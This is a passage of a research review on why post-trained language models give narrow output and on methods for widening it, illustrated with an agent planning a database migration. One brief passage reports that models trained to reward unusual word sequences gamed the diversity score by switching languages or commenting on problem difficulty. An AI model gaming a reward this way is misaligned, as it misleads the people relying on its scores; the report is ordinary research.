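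Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through post-training, all starting from the same base model. Think was trained to write out its reasoning, Instruct was trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero received only reinforcement learning. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to stories. Diversity was measured by the embedding distance between answers, and the table shows how much it changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

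| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety the most in both full versions. Preference tuning had a larger effect on Instruct than on Think, possibly because Think had little variety left. On a measure similar to the effective number of options, the number of distinct answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The vocabulary, however, often became more varied. On story prompts, Think's stories were much more alike than the base model's, even though they used a much wider range of phrases. Five database plans that differ mainly in wording would fit this pattern.

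Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data. Think was trained to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, while Instruct's data came from more sources. The comparison is confounded because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost diversity, so Instruct's smaller loss of diversity is partly a recovery from Think's larger one.

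More evidence points to the examples that models imitate. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found that two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time, on average across 20 models. They cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one recurring combination, a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of an open model.

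*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on more examples made stories less varied in content, such as their settings, genres and characters. The more closely a model matched the fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were. The paper also compared released base models with their assistant versions, up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models were more varied than smaller ones, but variety mostly fell with size among the assistants. Asking for several stories at once reduced the gap but did not close it. A stronger assistant may therefore suggest fewer ways to move a database than a weaker one, even if it has learned more of them.

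Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because training removes wrong answers. A base model that gets many sums wrong will produce many different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of correct alternatives by measuring diversity among correct answers alone. By that measure, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, around 60% on mathematics, and below 10% on one of the two programming tests. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, so variety alone would not be a good reason for an engineer to use its migration plans.

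The conversation format also narrows a model's output. Software wraps each user's message in a chat template, which uses markers to show who is speaking and where the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small assistants the same requests with and without the template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they asked one model for a random news story 1,024 times, the stories covered sport, health and politics without the template, but almost all were about science with it. Labeling the speakers in ordinary words also reduced variety somewhat, and a high temperature did not remove the effect.

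Yun and colleagues recovered much of the variety by changing only the format of the prompt, so at least some of the narrowing depends on the cues that make a model behave as an assistant. This complicates the inference by Karouzos and colleagues that the collapse is in the weights and can't be fixed at inference time alone. They based it on finding that diversity did not recover when they made Think skip its written reasoning, which does show that the reasoning format isn't the cause.

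### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning looks harmless in the Olmo table, but average diversity can hide the loss of a few rare solutions. Researchers look for that loss by comparing success in one try with success in many. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models on the first try, but that the base models overtook them when both had up to 256 tries. Many researchers concluded that the training only makes a model better at finding solutions it already had.

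Suppose strategy A solves only 70% of problems and strategy B solves only the other 30%. A model that picks each strategy half the time solves 50% of problems on its first try and 99.9% within ten tries. If training makes it pick A 90% of the time, first-try success rises to 66%, but success within ten tries falls to about 90%.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version. If each strategy can solve some problems that no other can, then any update that raises average first-try success must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. This trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because training can then favour it without lowering success on any of them. The trade-off can also be avoided when each strategy is the best at something, because an all-round strategy that is nearly as good everywhere can replace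 the specialists.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand the range of problems a model can solve. But the proof assumes that training only shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies, so experiments are needed to test whether training can create new ones.

The experimental evidence is less clear than the early graphs suggested. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine published models, including four from Yue and colleagues' evidence, and found that only one met a proper statistical standard for a crossover, and did so narrowly. Limits on answer length distorted many of the comparisons, because base models write long-winded answers and reach the limit before finishing. For one model, the same 1,000 problems gave no crossover with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, a doubtful one at 16,000 and a solid one at 32,000.

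Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 tries, while the two with 7 billion showed no reliable loss. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in four variations of the same method. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 tries and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout, so supervised fine-tuning, the stage that most reduces variety in Olmo's answers, need not reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

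The losses came from a small group of problems. Training improved average results on the hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of those that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. The base model solved two problems from one competition in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

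Part of the explanation is that training cannot reward a success that never appears. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores attempt $i$ by

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 attempts at a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, that happens in 85% of groups. Training on other problems keeps changing the model in the meantime. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found the losses concentrated on exactly such problems, and avoided them by holding the model close to its base version there.

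Two results from 2026 suggest that training can give a model solutions it didn't already have. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Its success rate within 1,024 tries rose early in training and then levelled off, while its first-try success rate kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening. The model is far larger than those that got worse in Yang's tests. However, a solution that first appears within 1,024 tries may already have been possible for the base model, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance on each try.

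Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a teacher write solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability before each round of reinforcement learning. Success within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. These models could therefore learn to solve more problems, but the gain depended on outside help from the teacher's examples.

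Nearly all of this research is about mathematics, so it applies to planning only by analogy. But an agent trained on software tasks with pass-or-fail tests could well have lost an unusual approach in the same way, if that approach seldom came up during training.

### Models that are too varied

Narrowing is common but not inevitable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by how often two answers to the same question coincide:

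$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2},$$

where $q(a)$ is the model's probability of answer $a$ and $p(a)$ is the share of people who give it. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied. If people's answers split 50:30:20 and the model's split 78:17:5, as in the typicality example, $R$ is about 1.7.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four were too narrow, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 (above 1 means less varied than people). On programming problems, where they compared program structure rather than exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people. Some of that extra variety may be error, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models'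 programs only had to be readable as code.

Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratio close to 1 on the surveys and towards 1 on the programs, whether a model started above or below 1. Springer and colleagues found instead that more examples made models narrower. Both results make sense if fine-tuning pulls a model towards the variety of whatever it imitates. It would then widen a narrow model trained on answers from thousands of different people, and narrow a wide one trained on answers from two teachers. For planning, matching human variety may not be enough, since a model only as varied as TSB's board papers would have offered one plan.

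### Options a model cannot produce and options it rarely produces

A missing option may be one the model cannot produce or one it rarely produces. In principle, a model can produce any text, because the formula that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, although sampling software may cut off the least likely tokens. "Cannot" here therefore means that the option would not appear within any practical number of tries.

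If an option appears with probability $p$, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

independent tries, or roughly $3/p$. At 5% that is 59 plans, and at 1% it is 299. For the staged move that preference training had pushed down to one plan in 5,800, it is about 17,500. Nobody will read that many, but a different prompt might make the plan a hundred times more likely.

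Much of the evidence suggests that when an option is missing from a model's output, the model can usually still produce it but rarely does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right after reinforcement learning but had got wrong before it, when always choosing the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. Yun and colleagues recovered variety by removing a template, and Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing with a prompt alone.

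The problems that Yang's models stopped solving are harder to classify, because a model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Yang therefore gave the trained models up to 4,096 tokens from the start of a correct solution to see whether they could finish it. On most of these problems they still reached a wrong answer, so the solutions they had found before training were, for practical purposes, gone.

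The same test would work on a plan. Someone could give the agent an opening sentence, such as "Move a tenth of the customers on Friday and keep the rest on the old host", and see whether it can complete a workable plan from it. If it can, the staged move was rare among the agent's options rather than missing. But whoever writes that sentence has already thought of the option, and a model working alone has to produce the first few words itself.

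## Ways to draw more varied options from one model

The simplest way to seek a different plan is to ask again, but a model with a narrow range of answers mostly repeats itself. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields in world history and repeated the request 1,000 times. The model named only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe or America. When they mixed random words into the request, it named 1,307 different ones.

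A model may be able to generate far more options than it does by default. Methods for drawing them out range from small changes in the request to retraining the model. For planning, these methods are useful only if the new plans work and differ in mechanism as well as wording.

### Separate requests, lists and turns

A user who wants five plans can make five separate requests, ask for all five in one answer, or ask for one plan at a time in the same conversation. Unlike separate requests, the last two methods let the model see its earlier plans and try not to repeat them.

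*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared separate requests, lists and conversations with equal budgets. Lists and conversations gave more varied answers than separate requests, with similar quality. On a set of school mathematics problems, which Alibaba's Qwen3 models got right about 90% of the time, separate requests produced the steadiest quality but the least variety in both the wording and the sequence of calculations. Answers with more varied wording often did not have more varied calculations.

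Asking a model for something different each time may not produce as much variety as people do. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools experiments that compared sets of ideas from people with those from GPT-3 or GPT-4. One experiment used both separate requests and a conversation in which a person asked for a different solution after each idea. The AI ideas were more alike than the human ideas in every comparison, by between 0.38 and 5.54 standard deviations. The models are old, and shared phrasing may explain some of the gap because similarity was measured with embeddings.

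Research ideas, unlike metaphors, have to be feasible, so they are closer to plans. According to *FlowPIE* (2026), earlier work found that asking a model for more ideas mainly produces duplicates. *FlowPIE* gets more variety by having the model explore published papers while it develops its ideas. Most of these ideas draw on about three papers. Because the method adds a search tool, its results are little evidence of what a model can do alone.

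### Asking for probabilities as well

Zhang and colleagues, who attributed mode collapse partly to raters' preference for familiar text, also proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several responses, such as five, with the probability of each, and tells it to sample them from the full range of possible responses. A stricter version allows only responses with a probability below 10%.

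The reasoning is that a narrow model gives the most typical reply to whatever it receives. A request for a joke therefore gets one particular joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes should get a spread similar to the one the base model learned. When Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, the probabilities it wrote down, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appeared in a large training corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12, where 0 means identical). These probabilities are still only generated text, so a model that writes "0.05" beside a staged move has not measured how often it would propose one.

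The main test covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 responses to each prompt. Verbalized sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from separate requests, measured with embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also followed one 70-billion-parameter model through post-training. After preference tuning, its poems kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity when requested separately and 66.8% when requested with verbalized sampling.

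They also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Separate requests | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little. For poems and stories, the probabilities made more difference than the list.

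The effect on quality depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that both lists and verbalized sampling made the writing worse, but larger models lost less quality and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Asking the larger models to reason first, or to produce several rounds of five responses, improved quality. However, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that verbalized sampling slightly improved the quality of two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on both of their writing tests. On one test, the Qwen model's diversity rose from 30.2 to 42.1 and its quality from 36.1 to 42.3, both out of 100.

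One experiment shows that the extra variety can make a model's output more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 30.6% on three mathematics tests when the questions came from separate requests, 34.3% when they came from lists, and 36.1% when they came from verbalized sampling. With several rounds of verbalized sampling, the average rose to 37.5%. The questions probably differed in more than wording, since rewording alone would be unlikely to raise the scores.

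It is less clear whether the method would find new mechanisms for a plan. An agent asked for plans with a probability below 10% could keep the same mechanism and switch to an obscure copying tool.

### Telling the model to avoid the obvious

Another approach is to tell the model that the usual answer won't do. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in the same study that questioned the two-cluster finding about metaphors. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics, including time, love and the internet. Besides the plain request, they used five rewordings that they had chosen in advance:

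1. Ask for a "creative" metaphor.
2. Ask for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés.
3. Ask the model to draw on an unexpected domain.
4. Tell the model that it is a poet known for startling images.
5. Tell it to consider what most language models would write, then deliberately do something else.

Each model answered each version 50 times per topic, for 54,000 responses in all. Variety rose strongly on the embedding measures. One of these, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. For all the models' responses together, it averaged 43.7 with the plain request and 120.2 with the poet prompt. The average dissimilarity between responses rose by about 30% with the poet prompt but by less than 10% with the instruction to avoid the obvious, the smallest gain of the five. Longer answers can't explain the results, because answers to the poet prompt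 were about a quarter shorter than answers to the plain request.

Schaeffer and colleagues then checked whether the metaphors contained more ideas. They had Claude Fable 5 sort 100 sampled responses per topic by core idea, for the plain request and two of the rewordings, and repeated this with a second sample.

| Measure | Plain | Poet | Avoid the obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest idea's share of classifiable responses | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
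| Commonest idea's share of all responses | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

The most common idea appeared clearly less often, but the increase in the number of ideas was not statistically significant. The count may have missed some new ideas, because it included only ideas shared by at least ten of the 100 responses. The proportion of responses that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45. Those responses could be one-off new ideas or just metaphors that are hard to classify, and the method can't distinguish between the two. They would matter most to someone hoping for a single staged move among many copying plans. The study did not assess quality.

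Making the most common option less likely could still help a planner. If copying's share of the database plans fell in the same proportion as the most common metaphor's share did, it would drop from 90% to about 65%. Plans to run in parallel or move in stages would then appear more than three times as often.

However, the model has to recognise the obvious answer. An agent that takes it to be "export and load" will think that a disk snapshot avoids it. The request should therefore define what counts as different. For example, the prompt in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), written for mathematics problems, counts two approaches as the same if they share a core mechanism, and tells the model to return fewer than requested if fewer exist. Letting the model stop early seems sensible for plans too, since a fixed quota encourages straw options.

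*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) includes a prompt for outlines made of four to six keywords for tone, format, perspective and focus. Any two outlines can share at most one keyword. An agent could meet that requirement with five plans that all rely on copying, by writing one as a checklist and another as a memo.

### Dividing the possibilities first

*SimpleStrat* (2024) borrows from survey research, where pollsters divide a population into groups and sample from each. The model looks for questions that would split the possible answers into groups, then estimates what share of the possible answers each group holds. Finally, SimpleStrat picks a group at random and adds its description to the prompt, so that the model must give an answer from that group.

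The *SimpleStrat* test used questions with many correct answers and sampled each one 100 times. Asked to name a Great Lake, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Lake Huron only once and never Lake Ontario, even at a temperature of 1.5. *SimpleStrat* covered up to five times as many correct answers as ordinary sampling. For story outlines, it produced about as much variety at a temperature of 0 as ordinary sampling does at 1, so it can add variety without the stray tokens that a high temperature produces.

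For the database, the model might begin with two questions. Does the application stop accepting writes while the data moves? Do all the customers switch at once? The answers define four groups:

| | All customers at once | Customers in groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Application stops** | Export, load and switch | Close one group's accounts for an hour, move them, then do the next |
| **Application keeps running** | Replicate all week, then switch | Write to both databases and shift traffic in batches |

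The agent's original five plans all belong in the left-hand column. The right-hand column contains the mechanisms those plans missed, and the agent would have to fill it even if it had never thought of a staged move. But the outcome depends on which questions the agent asks. If it had asked which tool should copy the data, every group would have contained a copying plan. Neither of the two questions leads to moving the deadline. To find that option, the agent would have to ask whether the work must finish by Monday.

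Good questions may well be easier for a model to generate than good plans, because a question can reveal a gap without anyone knowing what belongs there. But some gaps contain no worthwhile option. A combination of answers about a migration may describe no workable plan, whereas every Great Lake is a correct answer when the task is to name one. A model that has to fill the group for such a combination anyway will produce a straw option.

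The choice of groups can also hide rare options. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), the model names exactly five groups before it generates 150 responses. Its instructions are to prefer questions that split the possibilities fairly evenly over questions that isolate rare cases. That makes sense for collecting 150 varied texts, but someone who needs one good plan might want the rare case.

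### Varying the idea before writing the solution

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, started from the observation that repeated attempts at a programming problem often change small details and keep the same mistaken idea. Their method, PlanSearch, works as follows:

1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem.
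2. For every single observation and every pair, as well as for the problem alone, it derives further observations. Six observations give 22 starting points.
3. It combines the new observations in the same way and writes a strategy from each combination.
4. It supposes that the strategy is wrong, criticises it and writes another one.
5. It turns each strategy into pseudocode and then into a program.

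The observations are meant to give the model different starting points, so they don't have to be true. In the last step, the model writes pseudocode before the program, because a model that writes the program directly may ignore the strategy and return to its usual solution.

Two smaller experiments support varying ideas. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved more problems when given a summary of a correct solution, even a summary only ten tokens long. In the other, the model wrote five ideas for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs for each idea. Programs from the same idea tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail, so writing more programs from a wrong idea rarely helps.

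On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% of the problems on its first try and 55.6% within 200 ordinary tries. Within the same number of tries, it solved 70.2% when it wrote an idea before each program and 77.0% with PlanSearch. A model also judged whether pairs of programs used the same idea, and across methods and models, extra attempts helped more when the ideas varied more. This is stronger evidence of new mechanisms than any result from stories or jokes, because a program that differs from a failed one only in its wording would fail the same tests.

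PlanSearch often lowered the chance of success on the first try, because it spreads attempts over more ideas, including bad ones. It also wrote 300 to 400 programs for each problem, which is practical when programmers have tests to filter them. Wang and colleagues reached 77.1% with only 20 submissions by discarding programs that failed a few public tests. The agent with the database can't test that many plans, because it can rehearse one or two migrations at most.

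PlanSearch also helped least where a model already reasoned at length. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 90.8% with ordinary sampling and 91.3% with PlanSearch. It had little room to improve, so the small gain doesn't prove that reasoning models explore ideas well by themselves. Still, current models may gain less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

For the database, the agent might begin with four observations:

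- The new host has never carried a full Monday's traffic.
- One customer's records rarely depend on another's.
- The old host will still work next week.
- The application could send each change to two places.

The first two observations together suggest moving a small group of customers to see how the new host copes. The last two suggest running both databases for a while. The third raises the question of whether the deadline matters. None of the observations is a plan, so the agent can write them down without having thought of a staged move. But if the agent fills the list with facts about export speeds and disk snapshots, most combinations would lead back to copying.

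The fourth step of PlanSearch also uses criticism to produce a new strategy. The agent has to assume that the Sunday switch is wrong and write a different strategy, rather than add a load test to the existing plan. The new strategy may not send all of Monday's traffic to the new host.

Some versions take less compute. In one that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes, the model samples a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writes it out in full at the default temperature, so the extra randomness affects the idea without garbling the details. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), human participants wrote ten very short summaries, then made the ideas more distinct as they expanded them. An agent could do the same with ten one-line migration plans, since it is easy to see at that length if eight of them make a full copy and switch.

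### Adding random words

Luo and colleagues designed their method for long searches in which someone wants hundreds of options, such as looking for a research topic. Their program puts a random common noun before the request, as in "Related to FOOD". It also starts each new sentence of the answer with the first three letters of a random common word, and the model has to continue from there. In their example, a request for a topic in world history with "FOOD" and "Pas" might produce "Pasta and the silk road".

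With this method, GPT-5.1 went from 19 battlefields to 1,307, and 98% of its answers were still relevant. In another comparison, 250 ideas from ordinary sampling formed 35 clusters, while 250 from the method formed 244. A second pass to correct the grammar roughly doubles the number of tokens.

Random words give the model opening words that it seldom produces by itself, though they hardly count as outside help because they contain no knowledge about databases. However, the tests reward relevance, and a relevant plan can still lose data. Forcing random letters into every sentence seems especially risky in a list of commands. Luo and colleagues report that the method also performs well with only the noun, which would be safer for an agent that has to write precise steps afterwards.

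### Changing the model itself

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) argue in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* that models often fail to follow instructions to use a strategy they rarely produce. For example, an agent told to move customers in groups might, halfway through the plan, go back to moving them all at once. Several research groups have therefore changed the model's weights rather than relying on prompts alone.

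The lightest intervention changes a model's weights without training. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) identified weights that matter for creative requests but not for ordinary ones, then made those weights larger. People rated the altered models' unusual uses for everyday objects as more original and surprising but less useful. One highly rated suggestion was to turn a book into a giant marimba. The loss of usefulness is a bigger problem for planning than for writing fiction.

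In the same experiments, another technique, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes, did almost as well as *CreativityNeuro* on a test of naming unrelated words. But its gains did not reliably carry over to thinking of uses for objects or inventing game-show challenges. Success with jokes is therefore weak evidence that a technique will work for migration plans.

#### Rewarding quality and variety together

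Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained models with a reward called DARLING. For each prompt the model writes several responses, and a classifier decides which of them say essentially the same thing. The reward for response $y_i$ is

$$r_i = \text{quality}(y_i) \times \text{diversity}(y_i),$$

where diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from $y_i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that two of four jokes about programming use the same pun. Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two jokes score 1. Because the terms multiply, a strange but useless answer earns little, and so does a good answer that repeats all the others.

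Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for quality alone cut its number of distinct answers on a novelty test from 5.28 to 2.08. Training it with DARLING, which also rewards diversity, gave 5.49 distinct answers, and the model won more quality comparisons. Before DARLING training, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked to name one shop that sells leather wallets. Afterwards it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy.

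The results extend to competition mathematics, where answers can be checked. On four sets of problems, DARLING raised first-try success by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one, compared with training for correctness alone. Success within 128 tries rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points. Training for variety also made the models more accurate, perhaps because they explored more approaches while they learned.

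The results depended heavily on the classifier. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual sequences of words instead of different meanings, models working on mathematics learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. This raised the diversity score without adding new solutions, and first-try accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. A reward for varied plans would need a classifier that treats an export and a snapshot as the same.

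#### Giving each strategy its own label

Wu and colleagues wanted to guarantee that attempts are divided among strategies. They trained models on solutions marked with labels such as "Mode 1" and "Mode 2", so that a user could request each strategy by its label. If two strategies solve a problem with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each gets half of $k$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

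$$1-(1-p_1)^{k/2}(1-p_2)^{k/2}.$$

Splitting attempts evenly between two strategies is better than letting the model choose at random each time, even if it chooses both equally often, unless their success rates per attempt, $p_1$ and $p_2$, are equal. The gain is largest when the model favours the wrong strategy. Suppose the first strategy never works, the second works 20% of the time, and the model uses the second in one attempt out of ten. With ten ordinary attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. With five attempts at each strategy, it is about 67%.

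The clearest test was a number puzzle that a program can search either by following one line of moves to its end or by exploring many lines a step at a time. Models trained on both kinds of search still used mostly one kind on many puzzles, even when the training data contained equal amounts of each. Splitting the attempts evenly between the two kinds raised success within 1,024 attempts by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles that only one kind could solve. On harder mathematics problems, a Qwen model trained on solutions from two teachers matched in 256 attempts what ordinary training achieved in 1,024.

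The strategies in these tests were known in advance. Wu and colleagues also found groups automatically by clustering training examples according to how each would change the model's weights, which gave gains of up to 10% on another set of mathematics problems. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lets the strategies develop during training. The prompt identifies the model only as "role 1", "role 2" and so on, and each role earns a bonus for differing from the most similar answer given by another role, provided its own answer passes a quality threshold based on what the original model could do. Without a role number, the model behaves normally.

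The title comes from a test in which the trained model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with about 18 for the original model. The trained model's average score on general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. The wider evaluation includes scientific ideas, which makes it more relevant to planning than most of this research. But one of its main measures of variety is embedding distance, which the training also rewards. The model might therefore learn to vary the topic or style between numbered roles without proposing different mechanisms.

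#### Teaching variety from examples

*PRISM* has the model learn from several different correct answers to each prompt. During training, the program adds a small amount of random noise to a few special tokens in the input, and the model learns to use the noise to choose among the answers. New noise produces a different answer to the same prompt. On the story test, PRISM scored 41.4 for diversity and 51.0 for quality, compared with 42.1 and 42.3 for verbalized sampling. With 64 attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, PRISM solved seven, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods tied on the 2025 competition. Xu and colleagues took the varied answers from several teacher models, so the method needs other models for training, although the finished model can work alone.

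Springer and colleagues add short descriptions of things like the topic, the field and the people mentioned to pretraining documents, so that the model learns to write a description before the text itself. Post-training then teaches the model how to answer from a description, but doesn't change how it chooses descriptions. On stories, the method closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between a 2.5-billion-parameter assistant and its base model. It preserves variety only in what the descriptions record, so a version for planning would need documents labelled with the mechanism of each plan.

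## What self-critique finds and what it misses

An agent that has written one plan or twenty still has to find out what is wrong with them. It can reread each plan, look for mistakes and ask whether it has overlooked a better approach. The sceptical argument against relying on this runs roughly as follows:

1. The critic and the planner are the same model, so the critic knows nothing that the planner didn't.
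2. The critic reads the plan before judging it, so the plan influences the judgement.
3. The critic will therefore approve the plan's mistakes.
4. When it does ask for changes, it will ask for variants of the plan in front of it.

A model can catch mistakes in its own plan using the same knowledge that produced it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Someone who fills in a sudoku and then sees two 7s in the same row has caught an error without learning anything new. Approving mistakes is also a separate failing from proposing only variants of the same plan. An agent might be very good at finding flaws in the Sunday switch and still never suggest moving customers in stages.

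### Early doubts

In 2023 most of the evidence supported the sceptics of self-critique. Huang and colleagues asked models to reconsider their answers without any hint about which were wrong. According to Bohnet and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both did worse on school mathematics and common-sense questions after reconsidering, sometimes replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Some earlier successes had depended on outside help, and in some cases researchers had used the correct answers to guide the revisions, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026).

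Valmeekam and colleagues tested plans in the same year, using Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a robot hand moves blocks between stacks one at a time. The critic approved nearly all of the faulty plans. In a later test by the same research group, GPT-4 solved 40% of the puzzles unaided, 55% with its own criticism, and 87% with criticism from a program that checks plans perfectly. The model could evidently repair many of its plans once a reliable critic had rejected them, so the main problem was its criticism.

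### Checking a plan against written rules

Bohnet and colleagues tried again with models from 2024 and got much better results. Within ten rounds of self-critique, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on puzzles with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. When the model criticised each plan five times and followed the majority verdict, it reached 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it achieved with a perfect checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a weaker model, did not improve on Blocksworld, so a model probably needs a certain level of ability before its self-critique helps.

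The critic's instructions made most of the difference. Every action in Blocksworld has preconditions, facts that must be true before it can happen. For example, the hand can pick up a block from the table only if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block. The full prompt contains all these rules, along with instructions to take the actions one at a time, look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt and tested the shortened versions on 1,000 puzzles with three to seven blocks.

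| What the critic's prompt contains | Puzzles solved | Calls to the model per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the three-step check for each action | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| The three-step check without the rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Only an instruction to reason step by step | 57.5% | 3.4 |

About 56% of the first plans were already right, so critique with the vaguest prompt added almost nothing. Judging by the last column, this is probably because critics with vague instructions approved plans sooner, including bad ones, and the loop stops when the critic approves. A user who tells the agent to "criticise your migration plan" is giving it a similarly vague instruction.

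This is the best evidence against the sceptical argument. The planner also had the rules, so the critic had no extra information. It succeeded because it applied the rules one at a time, while the planner had to satisfy all of them at once.

The rules were also complete and exact, which is rare outside puzzles. Bohnet and colleagues repeated the test with simpler prompts and compared formal notation with ordinary English. With step-by-step criticism, Gemini's score rose from 39.2% to 65.0% in formal notation but only from 20.3% to 29.7% in English. An agent would write its database plan in English, and nobody has a complete list of rules for migrations.

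There is also a limit to how much better criticism can help. In one version of the puzzle, the actions had misleading names such as "feast" and "overcome". Self-critique with voting raised success from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as the 37.3% reached with a perfect checker. In both cases, the model still failed to generate correct plans for most of the puzzles.

A correct plan may still be a poor one. In an example from Bohnet and colleagues, the critic approves an eight-step plan that reaches the goal after six. The last two steps lift a block off another and put it back. The verdict was right, because every precondition held and the final state matched the goal, but the critic had no instruction to look for a shorter plan.

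### When a second look does harm

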